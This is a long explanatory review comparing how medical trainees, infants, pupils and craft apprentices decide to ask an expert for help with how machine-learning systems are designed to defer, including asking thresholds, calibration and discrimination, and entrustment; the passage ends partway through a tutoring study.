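# When learners ask for help: human apprentices and machines that defer to an expert

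## What it means for a learner to ask, and when asking pays

Help-seeking means asking someone more able for help during a task one is still learning to do. Educational psychologists began studying it seriously around 1980, and researchers on medical training later studied it on hospital wards. Machine learning researchers study the same problem under several names, including learning to defer, selective prediction and interactive imitation learning. In each case, a human or machine learner works on a task while a more competent expert is available, and someone has to decide whether the learner continues alone.

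### A doctor alone at night

In *First-year residents' experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*, Gilani, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2026) followed 20 first-year doctors at five Norwegian hospitals. One researcher shadowed them through emergency shifts and interviewed them afterwards. At the rural hospitals, the new doctors worked evenings, nights and weekends alone in the emergency department, with a senior mostly available by phone. One first-year doctor at a very small hospital said that nights had become less frightening within two and a half months because, "Now I know what to ask". The seniors lived nearby and would come in if a question was not enough. Trainees outside Norway also work without a senior on site. According to *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency*, trainees on overnight internal-medicine shifts at the University of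 Toronto can phone an attending physician (the fully qualified doctor in charge), but none is in the building.

Suppose such a doctor cannot tell, at three in the morning, whether a patient with chest pain may go home. The doctor can phone the senior and ask which blood test would settle the matter. This is a query, a request for information after which the learner keeps the task. The doctor can instead defer, by asking the senior to come in and make the decision. Or the doctor can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, and keep the patient until the day team arrives. Abstention becomes a help request only if somebody else takes over the task. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" also abstains, and may leave its user with nobody else to ask.

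Real requests are not always clearly queries or deferrals. A trainee in *Self-entrustment* made a clear query, phoning a supervisor to ask whether a patient with no history of asthma should get an inhaler or prednisone. But a junior doctor in *Ordering of computed tomography scans for head and cervical spine* described telling seniors "I'm really not sure", after which the senior sometimes saw the patient and decided, and sometimes just talked with the junior for longer. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of 90 studies, likewise found that the trainee starts the exchange but may or may not keep the patient afterwards. So among people, the expert helps decide whether a request ends as a query or a deferral, whereas designers of machine systems usually fix this beforehand.

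### Why a machine that only copies never asks

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying an expert. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes as fitting a model to pairs of situations and expert actions. Given a situation s (the sensor readings and the goal of the task), the model assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a. For each recorded pair, the penalty is −log π(a | s), where a is the expert's action. This penalty is zero if the model was certain of the expert's action and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty.

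A model fitted to ten thousand records in which senior doctors either admitted a patient or sent the patient home has two outputs. Their probabilities add up to one for any patient, including one whose disease appears nowhere in the records. The model has no output for "I do not know", and training never penalised it for answering.

The probabilities a model assigns to different actions are an unreliable guide to its uncertainty. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that demonstrators grasp sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim. Both grasps are fine, so an even split between them reflects variety among experts rather than ignorance. Some cloned models also output only a single action, such as one position for the gripper, and so provide no probabilities to compare.

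Giving a machine the option to ask for help is easy, but teaching it when to ask by imitation is hard, because the expert in the demonstrations knew what to do and never needed to ask. The right moments to ask depend on gaps in the learner's knowledge, which differ between learners and close with practice. A human apprentice watches the same kind of demonstration but already knows how to ask. The machine's inability to tell when to ask matters more because small copying errors lead it into situations that no demonstration covered (distribution shift).

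### Who decides when the expert steps in

Help is learner-gated if the learner decides when the expert steps in, and expert-gated if the expert decides. Roboticists call these "robot-gated" and "human-gated". *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) represents each arrangement as a switch that is either on or off. The expert's switch depends on the situation, the action the learner proposes, and the action the expert would take. The learner's switch depends only on the first two, so the learner has to guess whether the expert would act differently.

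However, expert-gated help requires a person to monitor the whole of training and intervene immediately in a dangerous state, a burden that Cai and colleagues set out to reduce. Hospitals combine expert-gated help with help that trainees request. Wiese and colleagues report that supervisors reread patient records, double-check findings, and step in if something worries them, while trainees also phone them on their own initiative.

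At one rural hospital in the Norwegian study, a nurse calls in the senior doctor whenever a suspected stroke patient is on the way, so the first-year doctor never has to judge whether to ask. A standing rule like this seems well suited to emergencies that are easy to recognise and dangerous to mishandle, but it doesn't help with other cases.

### Four steps to a good request

Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, divided help-seeking into five stages: becoming aware of a need, deciding whether to seek help, finding a source, getting the help, and evaluating the result. *Before They Ask* (Habibiabad, De Bruyne and colleagues, 2026) restates these stages. A later eight-stage model, which von Spiegel summarises in *Helping Students Ask for Help*, separates the early questions of whether there is a problem, whether it calls for help, and whether to go and get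 that help. A learner with a single expert on the telephone doesn't have to choose a source, and evaluation comes after the request, which leaves four steps.

1. Noticing the gap. One Norwegian doctor wondered after an examination whether the pressure on a small bone in the wrist had been firm enough. A doctor to whom the bone never occurred would have had nothing to wonder about.
2. Judging whether one can close the gap alone. Another, struggling with a urinary catheter for the first time, probed a little, dislodged some clots and got it in with a nurse's help. A call to the senior would have cost the doctor that small triumph.
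3. Weighing the cost of asking. The doctors in the study had a higher threshold for consulting seniors in the evening and at night.
4. Putting a question that the expert can answer. A senior on the telephone knows only what the caller reports, and one doctor worried about having left out something that mattered.

Theorists have been most suspicious of the third step. Early research on personality treated requests for help as a sign of dependence, and much of the later work focused on embarrassment and lost self-esteem. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, argued instead that making good use of other people's help is a learning skill. But she did not deny that asking has drawbacks. Pupils are expected to turn to the teacher for help, but those who do may appear not to have benefited from the teaching.

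When a learner stops at any of the first three steps and doesn't ask, an observer can't tell whether the learner saw no gap, expected to manage alone, or decided that asking wasn't worth it. Habibiabad and colleagues point out that an explicit request comes late in the process, so we learn little from it about people who never got that far. In many machine systems, the designer takes over the third step by setting the penalties, and the machine skips the fourth by handing over the whole case without asking a question. A single number, the machine's estimated chance of being right, then replaces the first two steps.

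### The asking threshold

How low must that number be before asking pays? Let p be the chance that the learner gets the case right unaided, w the cost of an unaided error, and c the cost of asking, with w greater than c. Being right costs nothing. Acting alone then costs w with probability 1 − p, which is (1 − p)w on average. Asking costs c for certain. Asking is the cheaper course when

c < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c/w.

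The asking threshold is 1 − c/w. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that using this threshold minimises expected cost for language-model agents, which carry out tasks for a person and can "escalate" a decision to that person.

Suppose an error is four times as bad as a question. The threshold is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If a question counts as a loss of 1, a learner who is 90% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.4 from going ahead and should not ask. At 60% the expected loss is 1.6, so the learner should ask. At exactly 75% the two choices are equally good. The threshold depends only on the ratio. It is 50% if an error is twice as bad as a question, 90% if it is ten times as bad, and 98% if it is fifty times as bad. So when errors are far worse than questions, even a learner who is nearly always right should ask often.

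A learner applies the rule to an estimate of p, which may be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also work out the effect of a constant bias. With a threshold of 75%, someone who overrates every chance by ten points will ask only when the true chance is below 65%. They will handle a case with a true chance of 70% alone, at an expected cost of 1.2, when asking would have cost 1. Someone who underrates every chance by ten points will ask whenever the true chance is below 85%, so they will ask, at a cost of 1, about cases that would have had an expected cost of 0.8 unaided. A larger bias raises the expected cost, provided that some cases fall between the right threshold and the shifted one.

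The derivation is short because it assumes that the expert is always right and always available, and that every request has the same cost c. Some deferral rules allow for a fallible expert, and they belong in the discussion of theory. Experts can also be hard to reach. One Norwegian doctor described evenings when they could go four hours without reaching an orthopaedic surgeon, and a patient's wait is part of the cost of asking. Wiese and colleagues found that trainees who ask too often lose credibility with their supervisors, so c may be higher for the tenth question of the week than for the first. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concede that real costs may be uncertain or vary with the context.

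The rule also assumes that asking removes the error. That is plausible for deferral to a good expert but less so for a query, because the learner still has to carry out the answer. One of the doctors in Norway, told only to put a high cast on a broken upper arm, placed it clearly too low.

The rule is also an odd fit for learners, because it treats each case separately and leaves out how asking affects learning. An answer today may prevent errors for years, which is a reason to ask even above the threshold. But Habibiabad and colleagues note from research on tutoring that learners who first struggle with a problem, even without success, can get more from the instruction that follows, which is a reason to wait before asking.

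### Calibration and discrimination

The decision to ask now depends on the learner's estimate of the chance of success, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of success. A calibrated learner is right in 80% of the cases given 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail, whatever the overall level of confidence.

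Two trainees, Ana and Ben, each face ten cases. Without help, each would get seven right and three wrong. Ana gives her confidence as 70% on every case, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the three she would get wrong. Ben gives 99% on the seven he would get right and 90% on the three he would get wrong. His figures are much too high, since he would get none of the 90% cases right, but they rank every case he would get right above every case he would get wrong.

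The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it without the curve, as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. All of Ana's pairs are ties, so she scores 0.5, which is chance. Ben's right answer got the higher confidence in all 21, so he scores 1. If he had also said 99% about one of the failures, seven pairs would be ties and his score would drop to 17.5/21, or about 0.83.

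With a question costing 1 and an error costing 4, the two trainees fare as follows.

| | Confidence on the 7 successes | Confidence on the 3 failures | AUROC | Cost at the 75% threshold | Cost at the best threshold for this trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 10 (asks ten times) | 10 |
| Ben | 99% | 90% | 1 | 12 (never asks) | 3 (asks below 95%) |

Ana does better at first. She accurately reports 70% confidence, so all ten cases go to the expert, which is better than making three errors. But moving the threshold can't improve this result, because no threshold separates the cases she would get right from those she would get wrong. Ben's problem disappears once someone who has kept a record of his results moves the threshold to 95%. Other people can therefore often correct for poor calibration, but correcting for poor discrimination requires new information about the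 cases.

Ana resembles the detectors described in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which look for conflicts between facts that a language model has stored from different dates. Their probabilities were well calibrated, with an average gap of under 0.02 between stated and actual frequency, but their AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. According to the paper, a detector that gives the base rate for every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which questions to hold back. Ben resembles a medical model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overestimates the risk of every one of them, an example from *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026). That paper cites a review in which 63% of models came with a figure for discrimination and only 36% with one for calibration.

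Most real learners are better than chance, but not perfect, at telling which of their answers are wrong, so avoiding errors means asking many unnecessary questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that answers 25% of questions wrongly. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining on doubtful questions, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it asked an expert instead of abstaining, it would be asking for help with all of those questions even though its own answers were correct.

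## How human apprentices decide to ask: observation in the workplace

Researchers have studied how trainees decide to ask for help by following them at work or interviewing them about the times they did and did not call someone. Most of this research comes from medicine, where a trainee who does not ask can injure a patient. Researchers cannot check these requests against the asking threshold, because doctors in training do not write down their chance of success before each case.

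### 216 hours with teaching teams

Much of the later work builds on *Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009), which studied teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine at three Canadian hospitals. The 124 participants were 31 attending physicians, 57 residents (doctors in specialist training), 28 medical students and eight nurses. The researchers observed the teams at work for 216 hours, held brief interviews afterwards, and then held 36 longer interviews built around video vignettes. The vignettes were meant to bring out influences that people act on without putting into words. A trainee who is asked directly why they didn't phone for help will probably give a clinical reason.

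Kennedy and colleagues sorted the influences on a request into three groups:

- The clinical question: how important it was, and whether the decision lay within the trainee's scope of practice.
- The supervisor: whether they were available and approachable.
- The trainee: their skill, their desire for independence, and their concern about being evaluated.

Several of these factors fit easily into the rule from the previous section. Clinical importance makes an error more harmful, skill makes the trainee more likely to be right, and an unavailable supervisor makes asking more burdensome. Evaluation and independence, however, matter to the trainee and hardly at all to the patient. Trainees believed that frequent or inappropriate requests threatened their credibility. If worry about reputation doubles the burden of asking, the confidence a trainee needs to act alone drops from 75% to 50%, and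 a trainee who is 60% sure goes ahead without help. That decision is correct given what the trainee stands to lose, but the patient, who bears most of the harm from an error, would have preferred that the trainee call the supervisor.

When the trainees in *Preserving Professional Credibility* did ask for help, they protected themselves by building a case for the request's importance, saving requests for a good moment, making a plan first, and choosing which team member to approach. Making a plan may well improve the question, since the supervisor can correct a proposal instead of starting from nothing. Saving requests is riskier because the patient has to wait too. In each case, the trainee has already noticed a gap they doubt they can close alone, so the difficulty is weighing the harm that asking might do to their credibility. Observation and interviews of this kind can show that trainees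 consider their credibility, but not how often this keeps them from calling.

### Rehearsing the question on a nurse

Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2021), in *An act of performance*, interviewed 18 residents at Amsterdam University Medical Centers, nine near the start of their training and nine near the end. Residents hesitated to use the word "help-seeking" or said they never asked for help, so the interviewer first talked about "checking" and "consulting" and used the term "help-seeking" only once the conversation was going well.

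These residents thought of asking for help as a performance. They expected the whole team to judge when, how and what they asked. They described safe patient care as non-negotiable, but they also wanted to show that they could work independently, keep their credibility and become accepted members of the team, and they weighed these aims when deciding whether to ask.

Wanting to be accepted often encouraged residents to ask questions. By asking nurses and fellow residents, newcomers learned how the department worked and built relationships that helped them later. The downside of asking depended heavily on who heard the question, so juniors would first show a heart tracing to a nurse or another resident and ask whether it looked abnormal and was worth a call to the supervisor. Jansen and colleagues compare this to rehearsing backstage, a metaphor they take from the sociologist Erving Goffman.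 A colleague who isn't the expert therefore helps decide whether the expert hears about the case. A count of calls to supervisors would miss every doubt that a colleague settled, rightly or wrongly.

Residents found it hardest to ask about minor matters, such as a slightly abnormal laboratory result. They recognised that asking was generally better for the patient, but felt that a doctor at their stage should cope. Seniors worried about getting a reputation for indecision, which one said "will stick to you". *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping* (2025) again reports that residents are deterred by an unwritten rule of independence and by supervisors' role as assessors. It adds that residents rotate between departments too often to build a relationship with any supervisor.

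Some of the Amsterdam residents had questions but no chance to ask them. One described a supervisor who arrived holding a sandwich, said there were 25 minutes for eight patients, asked whether there were any questions, and moved on. The resident still did not know why the plan was a CT scan and not an MRI.

All 18 residents worked at one university hospital, and they had a motive to present themselves well. They said that not asking had never made care unsafe. Jansen and colleagues doubt that care was always the best possible, and cite an earlier study in which uncertain residents did not seek advice and treatment could be delayed.

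### Claiming to be comfortable

A trainee who admits to doubt may also lose the task. In *Overextending*, Kshetrapal, Teunissen and Eppich interviewed 17 trainees, nearly all from one medical centre in Chicago, about going beyond what they knew they could do. Surgical and emergency trainees said that their specialties expected them to claim to be comfortable whether or not they were. One surgical resident would answer "yeah" while privately unsure of succeeding. The resident had heard a paediatric trainee admit to being scared of failing to secure a patient's airway, and the admission was well received. The resident thought that in surgery the attending would have taken over and put the tube in.

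Supervisors who try to decide for themselves when to step in can't rely on asking trainees how confident they are. Trainees will give the answer that lets them keep the task, even though they may privately have a good sense of their chances of success.

Kshetrapal and colleagues reduced the trainees' deliberations to four questions: can I do it, must I do it, do I want to do it, and is it safe? More advanced trainees also asked what they could be missing. Only they seem to have developed the habit of looking for reasons for doubt that they had not yet noticed.

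In two of the cases help came late or not at all. An emergency resident offered to place an intravenous line using ultrasound, though not very comfortable with it, and stuck the patient a couple of times before fetching a nurse trained in the technique. Either the resident misjudged the chance of managing alone or wanted the practice too much. In the other case, a surgical trainee recalled telling nobody, as an intern, that the drain controlling a patient's sepsis had come out. A furious senior telephoned the next morning to explain that interns don't know what is going on and must therefore "tell everyone everything". The patient came to no harm. The intern saw that the drain was out but may not have known what that meant, and so may have had no doubts about staying silent. An intern following the senior's rule would have reported the drain, but would also have made a great many unnecessary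 calls.

Trainees can also get help without asking for it. In *Supported independence*, trainees deliberately spoke their thoughts aloud so that a supervisor would offer the right amount of support. The supervisor decides to step in based on what the trainee chose to reveal, so the help is neither clearly learner-gated nor clearly expert-gated. The trainee also never has to make a request that might count against them.

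### Counting requests in Australian general practice

General practice allows a more direct test of whether concern about reputation deters people from asking for help. Australian trainees see patients alone, usually while a supervisor sees other patients in another room in the building. If trainees need help during a consultation, they often phone the supervisor in front of the patient.

Sturman, Tapley and colleagues (2020), in *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, surveyed 778 trainees, 89% of those eligible. After they sought help, 19% believed that patients thought less of their competence, 57% saw no change and 25% believed that patients thought more of it. One trainee in a separate focus group had found patients "oddly reassured" to be getting a second opinion. Even so, 55% of those surveyed were more comfortable presenting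 the case where the patient couldn't hear. The survey didn't include patients, so the figures on perceived competence are trainees' guesses.

Each trainee in this programme also kept a record of 60 consecutive consultations, noting whether they had sought help. Sturman, Tapley and colleagues used these records in *Utilisation of in-consultation supervisor assistance in general practice training* to check whether trainees who feared for their image asked less. Across 47,915 consultations, trainees sought help in 11.4%. Those who believed that patients thought less of them for asking did so about as often as everyone else. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of asking in the two groups and equals 1 if there is no difference, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.31. Even at the bottom of that interval, the fear would lower the rate only from 11.4% to about 10.5%. The result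 was less conclusive for trainees who preferred to talk out of the patient's hearing. Their odds ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.05, so a modest deterrent effect remains possible.

This is the best evidence against the idea that reputation keeps trainees quiet, and Sturman and colleagues suggest that trainees may care much less about personal discomfort than about patient safety. But the survey asked about patients' opinions, while the hospital trainees were worried about the supervisors who evaluate them. In the Australian survey, 97% of trainees agreed that their supervisor encouraged them to seek advice. Wiese and colleagues also report that a supervisor's intolerance may deter trainees only when the need for help is unclear. If so, an average over all consultations, most of them routine, could easily hide the effect. The researchers did not measure how complex each consultation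 was, so they couldn't examine the unclear cases separately.

The records suggest that clinical need drives many requests. Trainees asked more often about children and patients over 65 than about young adults. They asked in 14.5% of consultations in their first six-month term and in 5.6% in their third. Much of that drop probably reflects learning, but the two figures come from different trainees, and more senior trainees may have found other ways to get an answer. Trainees who looked something up during the consultation had 39% lower odds of calling the supervisor. Others saved their questions for lunch, and those questions are not included in these records.

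### How the supervisor reacts

For *With a grain of salt?* (2020), Sturman, Jorm and Parker held five focus groups with 16 general practice trainees in Brisbane. They concluded that a supervisor's response strongly influences whether a trainee asks again. Trainees avoided supervisors who had given poor advice or embarrassed them in front of a patient. One said his ego was "shredded" each time his supervisor showed off their expertise. The review by Wiese and colleagues adds two milder deterrents, which are supervisors mentioning that they are busy and complaining about earlier calls.

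Trainees also read meaning into ordinary replies. One asked a supervisor to come and feel a patient's abdomen. The supervisor asked what the trainee thought should happen. The trainee said the patient should go to hospital, and the supervisor agreed in a way that left the trainee feeling the request had been unnecessary. Others in the groups took "trust your judgement" as encouragement and said it had built their confidence. Open discouragement was rare. The only example anyone gave was an audible sigh on the telephone, which surprised the other trainees.

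Asking also took time. Trainees hovered in corridors to catch a supervisor between patients, and some waited up to 20 minutes. As they gained confidence, they learned to rule out anything serious, arrange a follow-up and raise the case later. That seems a sensible response to the difficulty of asking, provided that they had in fact ruled out everything serious. One trainee wanted the supervisor to check in regularly instead of assuming that all was well, which would have made the supervisor responsible for starting some of the conversations.

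A trainee could get through all four steps and still receive bad help. Some trainees had misgivings about advice to keep a patient at home but followed it, and later had to track the patient down after hours because test results showed an urgent need for admission. Others followed similar advice, saw it turn out well, and changed how they practised. A few ignored the advice and hid this from the supervisor. Sometimes the supervisor's answer covered only part of the problem. One trainee was advised to refer an elderly patient for a test of mental competence, when the larger worry seemed to be that a relative was financially abusing the patient. A supervisor can easily miss such things after hearing one sentence about a patient the trainee sees every week.

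The focus groups had 16 volunteers, so they can show what kinds of things happen but not how often. Sturman and colleagues suspected that some of the worst stories were dramatic exceptions.

### Were the requests warranted?

Finding out whether trainees ask too little would require reviewing both the cases they handled alone and those they asked about, and judging whether each one needed a call. None of these studies did this. The general practice records give a precise rate of asking, 11.4%, but that could be too low, too high or about right. Women in that study had 26% higher odds of asking than men, but that doesn't show whether the women asked too much or the men too little.

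Research on patient outcomes mostly measures supervision as a whole. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (2017) reviews 14 studies covering 38,483 episodes of care. Supervision was associated with better performance of some procedures, mainly resuscitation, and of some medical and nursing care in African health settings. None of the three studies of patient satisfaction found a benefit. These comparisons do not separate the help that trainees requested from the checking that supervisors did anyway. More recently, Gilani and colleagues used shadowing and interviews in Norway and found that residents were more uncertain when they did not know whether a senior would be reachable, but the researchers did not set out to measure patient outcomes.

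Interviews are biased towards doubts that trainees had but kept to themselves, because trainees cannot describe a doubt that never occurred to them. The intern with the drain could tell the story only because a senior rang up. This bias partly explains why study after study finds trainees who notice a problem and do not ask. Researchers need tests with known right answers to find cases where trainees did not notice the problem.

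### Crafts in which apprentices rarely ask

Anthropologists who studied older forms of apprenticeship found learners who asked very little and still became competent. Lave and Wenger (1991), in *Situated Learning*, explain this through "legitimate peripheral participation", in which newcomers do a small part of the trade's real work from the start and can watch the rest.

Becker argued in 1972 that apprenticeship is a flawed way to learn because teaching is scarce and each apprentice must take the initiative to get it. Jean Lave disagrees in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*. She holds that apprentices rarely need to seek out a teacher if everyday work already structures their learning. Her example is the Yucatec Mayan midwives whom Brigitte Jordan studied. A girl in a midwife's family hears about difficult births, runs errands and eventually comes along to a birth. Even after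 she decides to take up the work, she seldom asks questions. She takes over the routine and tedious parts first and the birth of the placenta last, which in Yucatán is the most culturally significant part.

Among the Vai and Gola tailors of West Africa, apprentices learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They started with buttons and hems, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later learned to cut the cloth. According to *Situated Learning*, this order minimizes failures, especially serious ones. This is probably because a tailor can resew a crooked button, but a bad cut wastes the cloth. The masters kept mistakes minor for as long as apprentices were likely to make them, so an apprentice who misjudged when to ask did little damage.

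On an American naval ship that Edwin Hutchins studied, novice quartermasters, who plot the ship's position, stood watch at sea only after several months of experience. Even then, an experienced colleague monitored them closely and could take over. In harbour, a team of six shared the job. Novices moved through the positions in the order that information travelled, from measuring depths and bearings to marking the chart. A sailor receiving a bearing had therefore usually taken bearings before, which helped the team catch mistakes. This arrangement also reduced the extra work of monitoring, because much of the checking was part of a job that somebody had to do anyway.

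Becker's complaint fits other trades better. Some American supermarkets had apprentice butchers run the wrapping machine in a separate room from the journeymen who cut the meat. One apprentice, sent to return some badly arranged trays, was scared to enter the cutting room because everyone there knew so much and he knew nothing. He knew he was ignorant, but he had seen too little of the work to have a particular question. Older high-steel construction workers hazed apprentices so roughly that it held back their learning. Lave accepts that apprenticeship can fail in these ways, and attributes the failures to how employers organise the work. Both sides rely on detailed descriptions of single trades, without error counts or comparison groups.

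It's also unclear how far the craft model applies to work that is mostly mental. Collins, Brown and Newman (1987), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, applied it to reading, writing and mathematics. An American Federation of Teachers article, also called *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, explains that a pupil can't watch someone understand a page the way an apprentice can watch a tailor sew. Teacher and pupil therefore have to make their thinking visible, for example by talking through a problem. As the pupil masters each part of the task, the teacher gives fewer hints and less feedback, and eventually none. Diagnosis is similarly hard to observe, since a supervisor can't see that a trainee has failed to consider a disease unless the trainee talks through the case.

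### Entrustment

Medical training formalizes this gradual withdrawal of supervision. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee still needs for each defined task. A trainee begins by only observing, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor on call, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which provides legal protection for doctors, describes the goal as progressive autonomy with an appropriate level of supervision for each patient.

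The largest change comes when the supervisor leaves the room. The expert can no longer see a mistake and step in, so much then depends on the trainee calling for help. Some checks remain. In *Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role*, the senior resident on call, who is also still in training, reviews each new admission whether or not the junior has expressed any doubt.

Supervisors appear to know how much they are relying on the trainee. Kshetrapal and colleagues cite earlier work by Kennedy's group, in which supervisors judged whether to trust a trainee by four qualities: knowledge and skill, conscientiousness, truthfulness, and awareness of their own limits. Trainees need that awareness to notice that they need help, and truthfulness to ask for it. Yet the trainees who say "yeah" when asked if they are comfortable are answering the same people who decide whether to trust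 them, so a trainee who hides doubts well could earn independence sooner than one who admits them.

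## Whether people know when they need help: controlled studies

In a controlled study, the experimenter sets the task and can count both how often people asked for help and how often they went wrong without asking. Such studies are somewhat less realistic, because no patient is at risk and usually no supervisor is judging the person who asks.

### A toy under one of two boxes

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two opaque boxes while the infant watched, then hid both boxes behind a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. When the boxes reappeared, the infant pointed to one and the experimenter pushed it forward. In a fifth type of trial, the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. Each infant had up to ten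 trials, two of each type.

Half of the infants first learned that they could ask a parent for help. In two training trials, the infant did not see where the object was hidden. The parent waited for the infant to look them in the eye, then pushed the correct box forward and said "Here it is, look." This was a deferral because the parent finished the task. The other 40 infants had the same training trials, except that the experimenter pushed the box forward and the parent never responded.

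Infants who could ask for help picked the correct box 66% of the time when they chose to point, compared with 56% for the comparison group and the 50% expected from guessing. But playing the game with a parent might have made the first group try harder. Goupil and colleagues reasoned that extra effort would increase correct answers, whereas well-timed requests for help would reduce wrong ones. Across all trials, the group that could ask gave a smaller share of wrong answers than the comparison group and an equal share of correct ones. Infants also asked more often when they had not seen the object being hidden and after longer delays.

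The match in correct answers is slightly closer than expected. With two boxes, an infant who has forgotten the right box will still point to it half the time, so asking should prevent about as many lucky guesses as errors. Chance variation might explain the match, since these infants asked only about 1.4 times each. Or perhaps the parent's involvement did make them try harder, and the extra correct answers made up for the lost guesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence that infants asked at sensible moments than that they asked only when they were about to be wrong.

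Fourteen of the 40 infants never asked for help. Their accuracy was 56%, the same as in the comparison group, while those who asked reached 72%. The 14 may have felt sure of themselves or not understood the game. They tended to have smaller vocabularies, though that difference could be due to chance. The sample was also selective, because the researchers left out another 51 infants, including 21 who would not point at a box in training.

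### Did the infants know they had forgotten?

Some researchers who study animals doubt that tests like this one show any awareness of ignorance, because an animal might learn that difficult trials rarely bring a reward and avoid them. Goupil and colleagues reply that their infants had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, too few to learn this, and that requests for help did not become more common as the session went on.

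Another possibility is that an infant turns to the parent whenever no answer comes to mind, without judging its own memory. Fifteen infants in the comparison group sometimes turned to their parents, but no more often on difficult trials, which Goupil and colleagues take as evidence against an automatic response. But nobody had taught those infants that looking at a parent produces the toy. The infants in the other group had learned this in trials where no memory could come to mind, and may have carried the habit over to trials where they had forgotten.

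Goupil and colleagues go further and suggest that the infants were conscious of their uncertainty. They rely on a general assumption that people can communicate only mental states they have conscious access to. One can reject this assumption and still accept all of the experiment's results.

Slightly older children act on their ignorance better than they report it. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much 3- and 4-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children judged their own ignorance fairly accurately when deciding whether to inform someone else, but overstated their knowledge when asked about it directly. According to the review *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, three-year-olds can say that they know nothing about something, but until school age they struggle to express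 partial knowledge, which is when deciding whether to ask for help is hardest.

A learner can ask for help at the right time without being conscious of a gap in their knowledge, as long as something in memory guides the request. Infants younger than those Goupil studied also seem to direct their requests sensibly. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed adult only when they needed information. Gweon and Schulz gave 16-month-olds a toy that didn't work, and the infants asked for help more often when the evidence suggested that they, rather than the toy, were at fault.

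### The hint button

By secondary school, pupils have plenty of opportunities to ask for help but often don't take them. Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied pupils who used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides them through problems step by step and marks each answer immediately. A help button gives increasingly detailed hints, the last of which states the answer. Using the early hints is like asking a question, while going straight to the last one is closer to deferral, although the pupil still types in the answer.

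The program logs every click. Ido Roll, a member of the group, told Education Week (2011) that 25% of pupils ask for help after one error and 75% try again. Pupils were still more likely to try again than to ask after five or six errors in a row, a pattern researchers call help avoidance.

A pupil who has given five wrong answers knows there is a problem. If they try a sixth time without asking for a hint, they either expect to succeed or think a hint is worse than another error. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues inferred from the logs that pupils hold several mistaken beliefs, including that an error is better than a hint and that only weak people ask for help.

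The scoring may encourage pupils to guess first. The program estimates a pupil's skill only from the first action at each step, and it penalizes a hint request as much as an error. When the penalties for asking (c) and for a wrong answer (w) are equal, the asking threshold, 1 − c/w, is zero, so a pupil who cares only about the score should always guess before asking. But neither hints nor errors affect the score after the first action, so the scoring cannot explain the sixth guess.

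Other pupils use the button often but learn little from it. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes pupils who click through the hints too quickly to read them, then follow the last one. In one geometry unit, 36% of all actions were abuses of the hints. If a run of rapid clicks counts as a single action, the figure drops to 14%.

These rates depend heavily on what the researchers count as a mistake. *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking* presents their first model of good help-seeking, which had 57 rules and classed 72% of pupils' actions as unproductive. They later relaxed the model, for example by allowing quick attempts at steps that a pupil had already mastered. In the first classroom trial, the system flagged only 17% of actions. To calculate from the logs what fraction of pupils' decisions to ask are wrong, researchers must first decide when a pupil ought to ask.

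### Teaching pupils to ask

The 17% did seem to matter, because pupils who made more help-seeking errors improved less between the tests before and after the course (a correlation of −0.42). If poor help-seeking caused the poor learning, teaching pupils to seek help better should have raised their scores.

Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) tested feedback on help-seeking in two studies, reported in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*. The first study, with 58 pupils, used a "Help Tutor" that displayed a message whenever a pupil asked for help too hastily or didn't ask when they should have. The second, with 67 pupils, added a classroom lesson on seeking help and exercises in which pupils assessed their own ability. In both studies, the comparison pupils used the ordinary tutoring program.

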